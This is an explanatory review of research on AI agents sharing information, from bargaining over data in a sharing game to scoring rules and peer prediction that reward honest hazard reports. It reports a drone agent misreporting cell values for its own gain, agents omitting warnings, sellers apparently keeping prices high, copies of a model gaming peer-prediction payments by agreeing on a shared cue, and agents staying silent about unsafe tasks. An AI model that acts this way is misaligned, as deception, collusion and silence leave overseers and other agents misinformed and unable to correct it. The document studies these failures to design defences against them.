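The researchers then tried three changes to the ordinary game. The first gave agents an explicit procedure, which was to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second gave the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece of information it truthfully shared. The third hid the other agents' progress. The table shows the average number of completed tasks for six of the models.

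| Model | No change | Explicit procedure | Bonus | Progress hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

The explicit procedure helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 most. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to half the ceiling. None of the three changes had much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hiding progress seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4's results, but they varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance.

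When an agent loses nothing by sending information, any bonus above zero makes sending the better choice for a selfish agent, so o3's improvement fits the idea that it lacked a reason to share. But sharing accounts for only part of the improvement. With the bonus, o3's agents answered 69% of requests, up from 60%, and submitted 77% of the tasks that were ready, up from 45%. Dividing the number of completed tasks by these submission rates suggests that about 77 tasks became ready without the bonus and about 129 with it. So agents got more of the information they needed, but roughly half of the gain came from submitting more of the tasks that were ready, which the bonus did not reward.

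The bonuses can also add up to as much as 40% of a task's value, because each is worth 10% and a task can need four pieces from other agents. In the game this money comes from outside, so the receivers don't have to pay it. Paying for each message also encourages messages that nobody requested. With the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents sent 126 truthful pieces for every 100 requests, up from 108. The extra messages do no harm in the game, because its software has the true values and ignores duplicates.

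### Did the agents know that they kept a copy?

One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept a copy of everything it sent. The agents' instructions use the word "transfer" for sending information and don't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent that took the word literally would treat each piece of information as something it could lose, like a seat on the cheap flight in the earlier example. Bargaining would then be a sensible way to protect its own tasks.

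The agents could have discovered the mistake, because pieces they had sent stayed on their own lists. The other models read the same instructions, and several shared freely. Misreading therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may be a large part of it for o3. The remedies don't show whether agents misread the instructions, because a bonus or a direct order could persuade even an agent that expected to lose the piece it sent. A better test would add one sentence to the instructions telling agents that they keep what they send.

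### The company setting

The agents may also have seen the game as a competition. Each saw a board that listed every agent's revenue in dollars and marked its own, though the board didn't rank them. Two other studies found that such details affect models. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios reduced the share of choices that were best for everyone by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more often when a game is about sharing with friends than when it is about business, even with the same payoffs. That estimate uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications. In both studies, cooperating could leave a player worse off.

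Hiding progress partly tested this explanation because it removed the revenue board. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, though only from 12 tasks to 25. o3's rose from 34 to 42, which is within the variation between runs, so the board was probably not o3's main problem. But hiding progress also removed public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. An agent could no longer read what it had written about leverage in the previous round, so even the improvements may have had little to do with the board.

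### Habits from training

Models could also bring competitive habits from their training to the game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Mini cooperated 6.3% of the time and Anthropic's four most capable models between 69% and 72%. The ranking was similar in the sharing game, where GPT-5-mini answered 45% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 88%. But cooperation also varied among models from the same developer, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's.

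Comparing models from different developers cannot isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in many other ways. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one of its games, a volunteer's dilemma where players could see forty past rounds, the raw models volunteered 70% to 81% of the time, depending on how much volunteers gave up, and the fully trained models volunteered 34% to 46% of the time. Most of the change in how models respond to a long history appeared after the first stage of this training, in which models learn from example answers.

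This is better evidence that training matters, but the habit need not be competitive. In another of these games, the raw models cooperated about 54% of the time whether cooperation brought others a large benefit or a small one, which looks close to random. Training may have taught the models to understand the payoffs, and a player who understands them has reason to free-ride. But in the sharing game, a selfish agent that understood the payoffs would be indifferent between sharing and withholding, so it would have no reason to bargain.

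Training can make a model less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to maximise its own gains in negotiations, and the model became less honest although nothing in the training rewarded deception. Training can also encourage honesty. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), Chen, Lin and colleagues rewarded small models for telling teammates useful facts about a table of ratings. If a fact raises the probability that each of two listeners assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2, each listener gains one bit of information, and the speaker receives a reward of two bits, less a small deduction for speaking. Repeating what everyone knows earns no reward, and inventing a rating brings a penalty.

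After training, all three of Chen and colleagues' models did better on seven kinds of teamwork they had not practised, and they disclosed more of their private information. Unlike the $1,000 bonus, this reward depends on how much a message helps its receivers and is needed only during training. However, it requires training tasks in which a computer can check every statement.

### Sharing among newer models

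The models in the sharing game are now more than a year old. Anthropic's 2026 study of multi-agent systems tested newer ones. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game together, with a shared forum and code store. The study measured how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well at both working on shared files and getting their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

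Agents can share little code without withholding anything. If they divide a project sensibly, they may rarely touch one another's files, and they can still exchange warnings on the forum. The study is therefore better evidence of how well agents coordinate than of whether they would help when asked.

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Five copies of a model had to predict the same eight unknown mathematical functions, and each had only eight test measurements per function. The agents had a message board but were not told to use it or to cooperate. Each was scored only on its own predictions, though pooling measurements would have helped them all.

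OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 about 29, while Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 posted none. Among OpenAI's four models, the more capable ones posted more, the opposite of the pattern with o3 and o3-mini. Argon 4 gained the most from the board, which raised its average score from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1. In one run, its agents asked each other not to use their measurements until they had a joint plan. In the matching run, Astra's agents started sharing only after they had used most of their measurements.

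Some messages came too late to help anyone. Claude Fable 5.1's agents usually checked the board, found it empty, solved their tasks alone and posted a summary at the end. When they had 16 or more measurements per function, no other agent read these summaries. Counting messages would have made Fable look like a modest contributor to the group, even though its reports had no effect on the other agents.

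Eichhorn and colleagues also removed the board and placed a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder, asking others to post their data. Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote messages in every run in which measurements were scarce. GPT-6 Luna wrote none in 30 runs, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the request. Some Fable agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might be untrustworthy. Ignoring a stranger's request for data also protects an agent's operator, so silence in a setting like this may reflect caution. Agents had much less reason for caution in the sharing game, where the requests came from named colleagues whom the researchers had told them to help.

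## False reports that nobody can check, and payment rules against them

In the sharing game, the researchers' software stored every true value, so it could pay a bonus only for true messages. When an agent warns strangers about a tool or a web page, there is often no such record to check the warning against. The sender can then misreport, meaning pass on information it knows to be false or distorted.

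### A drone that misreported its map

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two drones exploring a grid, each controlled by an AI agent. Every cell is worth −1 (a hazard), 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator picks four cells and sends their true values to the first drone. The second drone chooses a cell using only what the first drone tells it, and the first drone then chooses from the cells that remain. Each drone earns the value of its own cell. The researchers told both drones to maximise the team's total score first and their own score second.

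The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56.25%. It misreported values in all eight runs, at rates between 37.5% and 75%. Most of the false values were off by one point, with a 2 reported as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In one run the paper describes, each of the four rounds had cells worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. In the first round, the first drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2, so the second drone took the cell worth 1 and the first drone took the cell worth 2. The other three rounds went the same way, so the first drone finished with 8 points and the second with 4. In the last round, the first drone described the best cell as a hazard, and this false warning kept the second drone away from it.

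The lies in this run changed which drone got the larger share of the points, but they did not reduce the team's score, which was the maximum of 3 in every round. The first drone therefore obeyed the instruction to put the team first. An operator that checked only the team's results would have found nothing wrong.

### What else could explain the false values

Huang and colleagues do not name the model they used for this experiment. Their other experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now old. They also did not run a version in which the first drone had nothing to gain from lying, so it is unclear how many of the 72 errors were deliberate.

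Some of the false reports may have been copying mistakes. Each run contains 16 values, so a model that accidentally garbled one value in ten would make at least one error in about 81% of runs. Finding false reports in every run is therefore weak evidence of lying. The overall rate of 56% is stronger evidence, because few models copy short lists that badly. In the run described above, all eight false values also helped the sender, which is unlikely by chance. However, the researchers chose that run to illustrate deception.

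The instructions could also have encouraged lying. The paper does not include the prompts for this experiment, but in its description, the first drone may pass on the values faithfully or distort them. If the prompt contained similar wording, the model may have taken it as permission to lie.

Agents can also omit warnings or distort other information when they gain nothing by it. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents in a chain turned a phone's technical report into an advertisement. One report advised against using the phone at the beach or in a pool, and the finished advertisement left this out. Across all the advertisements, the researchers counted 61 distortions, including 32 omissions and 24 exaggerations. Advertisements are supposed to flatter a product, so this result doesn't explain the drone's errors.

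Huang and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that telling agents to behave well is often not enough if bad behaviour benefits them and nothing prevents it. They recommend, among other things, designing systems in which honest reporting is in the agent's own interest.

### Payment when the truth comes out later

A drone that visits a cell can discover what the cell is worth. An exchange can then pay senders according to how accurate their reports were, but a badly chosen payment formula will encourage them to exaggerate.

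Suppose an agent believes there is a 70% chance that a tool steals passwords. The agent gives the exchange a probability, and the exchange later learns the outcome, which counts as 1 if the tool steals passwords and 0 if it doesn't. One obvious rule is to pay the agent 1 minus the distance between its forecast and the outcome. An honest forecast of 0.7 then earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A forecast of 1 earns 0.7 on average, so the agent earns more by claiming to be certain.

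A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating its true belief. The best-known example, the Brier score, uses the squared distance. The payment is 1 minus the squared error, and the same agent now earns 0.79 with an honest forecast, 0.75 if it says 0.5, and 0.70 if it says 1. In general, an agent that believes q and reports r expects to earn

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

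Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. Any exaggeration or understatement reduces the expected payment by the square of its size.

### Payment by comparison with another observer

Many warnings are never confirmed or refuted, because the web page changes, the toolmaker deletes the tool, or nobody thinks the warning is worth investigating. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction for such cases. An observer reports only what it saw. The exchange uses that report to calculate the chance that a second observer will report the same thing, then scores this forecast with a proper scoring rule.

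Suppose one tool in five is dangerous. An agent that inspects a tool detects the danger with probability 0.8 if the tool is dangerous, and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 if it is safe. An inspection therefore produces a sighting in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of cases, and two thirds of those sightings are correct.

An agent that has seen a hazard estimates that a second, honest agent will report one with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.567. An agent that has seen no hazard estimates 0.137. The exchange treats a report of "hazard" as a forecast of 0.567 and a report of "no hazard" as a forecast of 0.137. It then pays the first agent 1 minus the squared error of its forecast, counting the second agent's report as 1 if it is "hazard" and 0 if not. The table shows the first agent's expected payment.

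| What the agent saw | Reports "hazard" | Reports "no hazard" |
|---|---|---|
| a hazard | 0.754 | 0.570 |
| no hazard | 0.697 | 0.882 |

In both rows, an observer earns more by being honest. Miller and colleagues proved that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium in such a scheme, meaning no observer can gain by lying if the others are honest.

The payment also has to make inspection worthwhile. In this example, an agent that never opens the tool and always reports "no hazard" earns 0.807 points on average, while one that inspects and reports honestly earns 0.851. An agent will skip the inspection if it costs more than the 0.044 points it adds. Miller and colleagues point out that the payments can be scaled up to encourage effort. If an inspection costs one cent, each point has to be worth about 23 cents.

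Most of that money would go to agents just for submitting a report. The exchange could subtract a fixed amount from every payment without changing which report is best. But if it subtracted 0.8, an agent that had seen a hazard would expect to lose money by reporting honestly, because its expected score is only 0.754. It would do better to report nothing, unless the exchange required a report from every agent that accepted the job.

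### When every agent reports "no hazard"

Always reporting "no hazard" is also an equilibrium. If all agents do this, each forecasts 0.137 and the other's report always counts as 0, so each earns 1 − 0.137² = 0.981. Honest agents earn less, 0.851 on average, and they also bear the cost of inspection. An agent that saw a real hazard and reported it while the others kept reporting "no hazard" would earn only 0.679.

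Agents might well reach this outcome. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents sold identical goods over ten rounds and could message one another. Their instructions didn't mention cooperating on prices, but prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs. In one run, the sellers settled on the same price in the first round and later wrote about avoiding price wars. Agreeing to report "no hazard" would be easier, because that is already the most common honest answer.

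An exchange could break up such an agreement by occasionally having an expert establish the truth. Suppose it scores audited reports against the truth, treating "hazard" as a 66.7% forecast of danger and "no hazard" as a 5.3% forecast. An agent that has seen a hazard then gains 0.377 from honesty if its report is audited, but loses 0.302 if it isn't and everyone else reports "no hazard". The exchange would have to audit about 45% of reports before honesty became the better choice. If it instead paid a flat fee for every unaudited report, agents would gain nothing by agreeing with each other, so even rare audits would favour honesty. A 2016 paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown on using limited access to the truth is subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*. Even with a flat fee, the exchange would have to audit often or pay a lot for audited reports to cover agents' inspection costs.

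### Comparing reports on many tools

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) studies people who judge many items for pay, such as online workers labelling pictures. These workers have no opinion until they make the effort to form one, so the payment has to reward effort as well as honesty. The same applies to AI agents, which have no opinion of a tool until they open it.

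Their rule pays for agreement on the same item, but subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. Suppose two agents each inspect several tools, including some that both inspect. An agent gains 1 when their reports on a shared tool match, and loses 1 when its report on one tool matches the other agent's report on a different tool.

If both agents are honest, their reports on the same tool match 79.2% of the time. Their reports on different tools match 63.5% of the time, because most reports are "no hazard". Each agent therefore earns 0.792 − 0.635 = 0.157 on average. If both always report "no hazard", their reports match 100% of the time whether the tools are the same or different, so they earn nothing.

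The rule also rewards individual warnings. After a sighting, a report of "hazard" has a 56.7% chance of matching the other agent's report on the same tool and a 24% chance of matching its report on a different tool. The difference adds 0.327 to the agent's expected pay, and a denial subtracts the same amount. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that in their model, making the effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more.

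The multi-task rule also requires much less information. The earlier scheme depends on knowing how common hazards are and how well agents detect them. Suppose its payments are based on one tool in five being dangerous, but the agents know that the true figure is one in fifty. An agent that sees a hazard expects a second agent to report one with probability 0.198. This is closer to the forecast the scheme attaches to a "no hazard" report (0.137) than to the one it attaches to "hazard" (0.567), so the agent earns more by denying what it saw. Under the multi-task rule, "hazard" is still the better report, because 0.198 is well above 0.114, the proportion of all inspections that produce a sighting when one tool in fifty is dangerous.

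*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) presents a rule with a stronger guarantee. Under this rule, honesty is an agent's best strategy whatever strategies the others use, and the agents need to share only a fixed number of tasks.

### What happens when the observers are copies

These calculations assume that the two agents' errors are independent, which may not hold for copies of one model. If one agent sees a hazard and a second, independent agent sees it too, the probability that the tool is dangerous rises from 66.7% to 94.1%. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, it stays at 66.7%.

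The exchange would overpay such copies. They always agree about the same tool, so under the multi-task rule each earns 1 − 0.635 = 0.365 for honest reports. That is more than twice what independent agents earn, even though a second opinion from a copy is worth less than one from an independent agent.

Honesty can also be unprofitable when copies share a blind spot. Suppose one agent recognises a malicious tool, like the ClawHub skill that no antivirus program flagged, but knows that only 5% of its peers would. It expects almost all of them to report "no hazard". Under both payment rules, it would then earn more by denying the hazard, and would lose money by giving the warning that the others most need.

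Finally, copies may give matching reports because both rely on something unrelated to the hazard. Suppose both agents skip the inspection and report "hazard" whenever a tool's name has an even number of letters, which is true of half the tools. They always agree on the same tool but only half the time on different tools. The table compares this with the other strategies. Its two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

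| What both agents do | Average pay under peer prediction | Average pay under the multi-task rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and report honestly | 0.851 | 0.157 |
| Always report "no hazard" | 0.981 | 0 |
| Always report "hazard" | 0.812 | 0 |
| Decide by the tool's name | 0.897 | 0.5 |

Under the multi-task rule, deciding by name pays more than three times as much as honesty. This doesn't contradict Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, because their agents cannot coordinate on such a shared cue. Human workers would probably have to arrange this in advance, but copies of a model might do it spontaneously, for example if they all distrust the same kinds of names. No rule based only on the reports can distinguish agreement caused by the hazard from agreement caused by the name.

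The exchange could reduce the problem by comparing agents built on different developers' models, to the extent that those models make different mistakes. It would also have to make sure that one operator does not control both agents through fake identities. It would still need audits for hazards that most models miss.

### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested a form of peer prediction on language models answering questions. Two models, the "source" and the "target", answer the same question. A third, the "expert", predicts the target's answer twice, once after seeing the source's answer and once without it. The method compares the two probabilities the expert assigns to the target's actual answer.

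In the example of the dangerous tools, learning that one honest agent saw a hazard raises the expert's predicted chance of a second sighting from 24% to 56.7%. If the second agent does report a hazard, the first agent's report has multiplied the predicted chance of that outcome by 2.4, a gain of about 1.2 bits of information. If the second agent always reports "no hazard", the first agent's report cannot improve the prediction and earns nothing.

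When the models under test were much more capable than the model checking them, the method identified honest models better than the usual approach of asking another model to judge the answers. This matters for hazard reports because the exchange's own model may be weaker than the agents that send them. But answering a question takes less effort than inspecting a tool, and an agent in an exchange may know the payment rule and try to exploit it. The experiment therefore supports using peer prediction to measure honesty more than using it to pay for warnings.

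### Banks that under-report suspicious customers

Banks face a similar problem with money laundering. Criminals move money through several banks, so each bank sees only part of the trail. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, modelled a system in which each bank trains a detection model on its own transactions and sends the model, but not the transactions, to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the models and returns the result to all the banks.

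A bank has several reasons to understate its suspicions. Strong suspicions lead to investigations that it has to pay for. Its model may reveal information about its customers to competitors. Strict monitoring also delays payments and freezes innocent accounts, so customers may move to a less strict bank. All the banks share the benefit of catching criminals, which creates the same moral hazard as when agents leave the inspection of tools to others.

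Ni and colleagues propose to reward banks using a proper scoring rule once investigators establish whether a transfer was criminal. The reward is lower penalties or better access to shared information, so the regulator doesn't need to pay cash. In their example, a bank believes that three transfers are criminal with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Honest reports earn an expected 2.39 points. If the bank reports each probability a fifth lower, the formula gives 2.33. Ni and colleagues give 2.357, which understates how much the bank loses by lying.

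The bank also earns credit for every period in which its estimate was on record before the confirmation. Earlier periods count for less, but an earlier warning still earns more in total. If each step back reduces the credit by 10%, a perfect estimate on record for five periods earns 3.69 points, compared with 0.9 for one submitted in the last period.

A bank could still save on investigations by understating its suspicions. But Ni and colleagues assume that investigations depend on the average of all the banks' reports, so one bank among a hundred can reduce its own burden only slightly. In a large group, almost any understatement therefore loses a bank more in credit than it saves on investigations, but in a small group, banks would still understate a little.

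### Why a duty to share can backfire

A regulator could instead require banks to share their models. It can easily check that a bank has sent a model, but not whether the model reflects the bank's real suspicions. Ni and colleagues argue that under strong competition, banks will send the required models but distort them. The combined model may then be worse than the honest one each bank could have built alone, and the banks still bear the expense of taking part.

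Their formal result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They prove that voluntary sharing without payment does worse than no sharing at all, but they don't prove this for mandated sharing. They prove only that a mandate does worse than the paid scheme if competition is strong enough. They assume that every report under the mandate is fully informative, so its disadvantages come from leaked information and lost customers rather than from lies. In their simulations, banks working alone achieve 54% of the best possible welfare, a mandate 56% and the paid scheme 87%.

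The result for unpaid sharing also depends heavily on two assumptions: that reports become uninformative as competition grows, and that distorted reports make detection worse than it would be without sharing. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive these assumptions from the full model, although both hold in a simpler one. The argument shows how sharing could backfire but gives little indication of how often it would.

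A separate test used 1.4 million artificial transactions from seven markets, fewer than 1% of them criminal. The researchers imposed the understatement by scaling the models down by a fifth, rather than letting the simulated banks choose how much to lie.

| Arrangement | Criminal transfers missed | Innocent transfers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 21.9% | 2.8% |
| Sharing with understatement | 19.8% | 4.1% |
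| Honest sharing | 10.4% | 5.7% |

Even with this moderate understatement, fewer criminal transfers were missed with sharing than without it. Honest sharing more than halved missed transfers but doubled the rate of false alarms. If 1% of transfers are criminal, it produces about 25 extra false alarms for each extra criminal transfer it catches. This helps explain why a bank's customers might prefer a less vigilant competitor.

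### Which reports ever receive a score

The payment scheme for banks also depends on which transfers investigators examine. Ni and colleagues describe banks as getting credit when a transfer turns out to be criminal. If banks were scored only in those cases, they would do best to call every transfer criminal, because false alarms would never lose them credit. The scoring rule encourages honesty only if banks are also scored on transfers confirmed to be innocent.

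The scheme also assumes that a bank's own report doesn't affect whether the truth comes out. Ni and colleagues suggest that audits, court orders or later defaults could reveal it independently. But they also say the process usually begins when a bank flags a suspicious transfer. A bank that says nothing about a criminal customer may therefore prevent the investigation that would have exposed its silence. The same could happen with AI agents if investigators examine only the tools that an agent has already reported.

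## Agents that see an unsafe task and stay silent

Often several agents see the same hazard, and one report would protect them all. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game in which every player wants someone to act but would rather leave it to another player. If they all wait, they all lose.

### More witnesses, fewer reports from each

Suppose several agents notice that a colleague's task is about to delete a database they all use. If at least one of them reports it, every witness gains 4 points, but each witness that reports loses 1, leaving it with 3. A witness that stays silent gets 4 if another reports and 0 if nobody does. Silence is therefore the better choice only if another witness reports, whereas in the earlier free-riding example it was better whatever the others did.

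The game has equilibria in which one witness reports and the rest stay silent, but identical agents that cannot consult one another have no way to settle which of them it should be. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of the n witnesses stays silent with the same probability q. Reporting and silence must then be equally good, because otherwise every witness would choose the better one. The other n − 1 witnesses all stay silent with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so

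3 = 4 × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4.

With two witnesses, q is 1/4, and the chance that both stay silent is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%. With ten witnesses, q is the ninth root of 1/4, which is 0.857, and the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.857¹⁰, or about 21%.

| Witnesses | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 29.3% | 17.7% |
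| 10 | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 24.7% |

Each witness has an expected payoff of 3 regardless of how many witnesses there are, which is the same as it would get by always reporting. So on average, the witnesses gain nothing by hoping that someone else will report.

An exchange could ask for volunteers privately and pick only one of them to report. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that even then, a larger group is more likely to produce no volunteer. In the database example, this arrangement would reduce the chance of silence to about 2% with two witnesses and 8% with ten.

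People only partly follow the theory. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students play a game in which a thief could take 50 units from each member of a group. Any victim could pay 25 units to recover everyone's money. Victims paid 47% of the time in groups of two and 24% in groups of five, while the theory predicted 50% and 16%. The larger groups still recovered the money about as often as the smaller ones, because they had more potential volunteers and each volunteered more often than predicted.

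In other groups, acting cost one victim 25 and the others 35. The victim with the lower cost was soon almost the only one to act. In groups of five, that victim acted 84% of the time in the last five of the fifteen rounds, and the others hardly ever did. Copies of one AI model have no such obvious volunteer, but their operator could create one by making a particular agent responsible for reporting.

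The theory also assumes that one volunteer is certain to succeed. When agents look for a hazard, however, more effort only raises the chance of finding it. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) shows that in such cases a larger group may be either more or less likely to succeed.

### When a report loses the team its reward

*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, by Avyay Casheekar and Hariganesh Tangirala, studies a team whose members may all prefer silence, unlike the witnesses in the database example, who all wanted someone to report. The paper is partly motivated by a July 2026 incident. In the transcripts they reviewed, investigators of that incident found no agent that tried to alert humans.

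In the game, the team earns a shared reward for every completed task, whether or not the task is safe. Any witness can stop a task by reporting it, but then the whole team, including the reporter, loses the reward for that task. An agent must report either all the tasks it witnesses or none of them.

An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe tasks. The fine applies even if another witness reported the task, so each witness has its own duty to report. Fines reduce the team's shared reward, so if they are high enough, the team does best when everyone reports. Casheekar and Tangirala ask whether a team that has learned to stay silent will learn to report through further training.

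Suppose that all the agents share one policy, meaning a rule that sets the probability of each action. Each agent stays silent with probability p and decides independently of the others. A task with k witnesses goes ahead only if all k stay silent, which happens with probability pᵏ. If the tasks are worth B in total, the team expects to earn Bpᵏ from them. If a completely silent team would expect fines of D, this team expects to pay Dp. Its expected reward is therefore

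Bpᵏ − Dp.

The table works this out for B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4.

| Probability of silence, p | Expected benefit, p⁴ | Expected fines, 1.5p | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.656 | 1.35 | −0.694 |
| 0.72 | 0.269 | 1.08 | −0.811 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.75 | −0.688 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A team that always reports earns 0, while a silent team earns −0.5. But training changes p in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected reward, and a small step away from silence lowers it. If p falls from 1 to 0.99, the chance that the task goes ahead falls to 0.99⁴, or about 96%. The team loses 0.039 in benefit and saves only 0.015 in fines, so the next step of training pushes it back toward silence.

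This happens because any one of the four witnesses can stop the task. When each becomes 1% less likely to stay silent, the chance of earning the reward falls by almost 4%, while the fines fall by only 1%. The reward minus fines is lowest when each witness stays silent with probability p ≈ 0.72, where the slope, 4p³ − 1.5, is zero. A team that starts below this point learns to report, and one that starts above it learns to stay silent.

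At complete silence the slope is kB − D, so the fines must exceed kB before a silent team begins to learn to report. That threshold is 4 in this example and would be 8 with eight witnesses per task, although reporting is the best policy whenever the fines exceed 1. Extra witnesses give an unsafe task more chances to be stopped once agents are willing to report, but they also make it harder for a silent team to start reporting.

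The trap also depends on what triggers the fine. If the auditor fined the team only when an unsafe task went ahead, the expected fines would be 1.5p⁴ and the expected reward −0.5p⁴. The reward would rise steadily as silence became less likely, so the trap would disappear. Casheekar and Tangirala make this comparison for a single task with two witnesses, and caution that the result may not hold with several tasks or with other costs of silence.

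### Separate policies and common draws

Suppose each of the four witnesses has its own policy. The first witness's silence preserves the task's benefit of 1 only if the other three also stay silent, so its silence is worth at most 1 to the team. If its own expected fine is 1.2, training moves it towards reporting, whatever the others do. Once it reports reliably, the task no longer goes ahead, so the others' silence gains the team nothing. An expected fine of 0.1 for each of them is then enough to teach them to report too.

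These fines add up to 1.5, the same total that failed under a shared policy. They work only because most of the total falls on one witness. If the auditor divided it equally and every witness started out silent, each would face an expected fine of 0.375 but keep a benefit of 1 by staying silent, so none would learn to report.

Casheekar and Tangirala turn this reasoning into a test for any division of agents into groups whose members share a policy. For each group, the auditor adds up the benefits of the tasks its members witness, counting each task once for each member who witnesses it. If the group's expected fines exceed this sum, the group will learn to report. The auditor then crosses out that group and all the tasks its members witness, recalculates the sums for the remaining groups, and repeats the process.

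If the auditor can cross out every group this way, training that follows the exact slope of the expected reward leads every agent to report, from any starting point where no probability is exactly 0 or 1. If some groups remain, they will end up silent when the team starts close enough to silence, except in borderline cases where a group's fines exactly equal its sum. In the example, the fines on the first group must exceed 1 if the four witnesses have separate policies, 2 if they share policies in pairs, and 4 if they all share one.

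Another solution keeps the shared policy but uses a single random draw for all the agents, so that they either all report or all stay silent. The task then goes ahead with probability p instead of p⁴. The expected reward becomes (B − D)p, or −0.5p in the example, so any increase in the probability of reporting improves it. One agent's report can no longer lose the reward while the others are still fined for silence.

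Copies of a language model don't automatically have this advantage. They share a policy, but they usually choose their words through separate random draws, and they may have read different messages. A common draw would also make the team stop or allow all tasks together, even when some are safe and others are not.

### What happened in the trials

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions by training small neural networks. They generated 24 witness graphs, which record which agents witness which tasks. Each graph had 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task. The agents faced eight recurring situations, four in which every task was unsafe and four in which every task was legitimate. They had to learn which were which from the rewards. A team that reported everything would have stopped the legitimate work as well.

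The networks first trained on the team reward alone, until each agent reported only 11 to 15 times in a million decisions, and then continued training with audits. The main comparison was between "witness groups", which never put two witnesses of the same task in one network, and "shuffled groups", which had the same sizes but assigned agents at random. Both received identical audits. The researchers ran each arrangement twice on every graph and counted a run as a full recovery if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate tasks went ahead. The table also includes several other arrangements with the same audit budget.

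| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Full recoveries out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all agents | 99.99% | 0 |
| Shuffled groups | 84.79% | 0 |
| Witness groups | 51.20% | 9 |
| Witness groups, every agent equally likely to face an audit | 99.95% | 0 |
| A separate network for each agent | 71.33% | 0 |
| One network with a common draw | under 0.01% | 48 |

Witness groups completed 33.59 percentage points fewer unsafe tasks than shuffled groups, with a 95% interval from 21 to 45 points. But half of the unsafe tasks still went ahead, and eight of the nine full recoveries came from one type of graph, in which neighbours on a ring witness the same tasks.

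Part of the difference also came from the audits, which the researchers had designed for the witness groups. When they designed audits for the shuffled groups instead, the gap narrowed to 26 points. When they also doubled the budget, the gap fell to under 5 points and could have been due to chance.

Giving each agent its own network did worse than using witness groups, even though it separates witnesses completely. The audits concentrated on the agents that were cheapest to check and left 40 to 51 of the 64 unaudited. An unaudited agent with its own network is never fined for silence, whereas in a shared network, fines on a few members can change the behaviour of the whole group.

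The common draw worked in every run, as the theory predicts. But it also changed how the training algorithm explored and how large its updates were, so the better-shaped reward may not be the only reason it worked.

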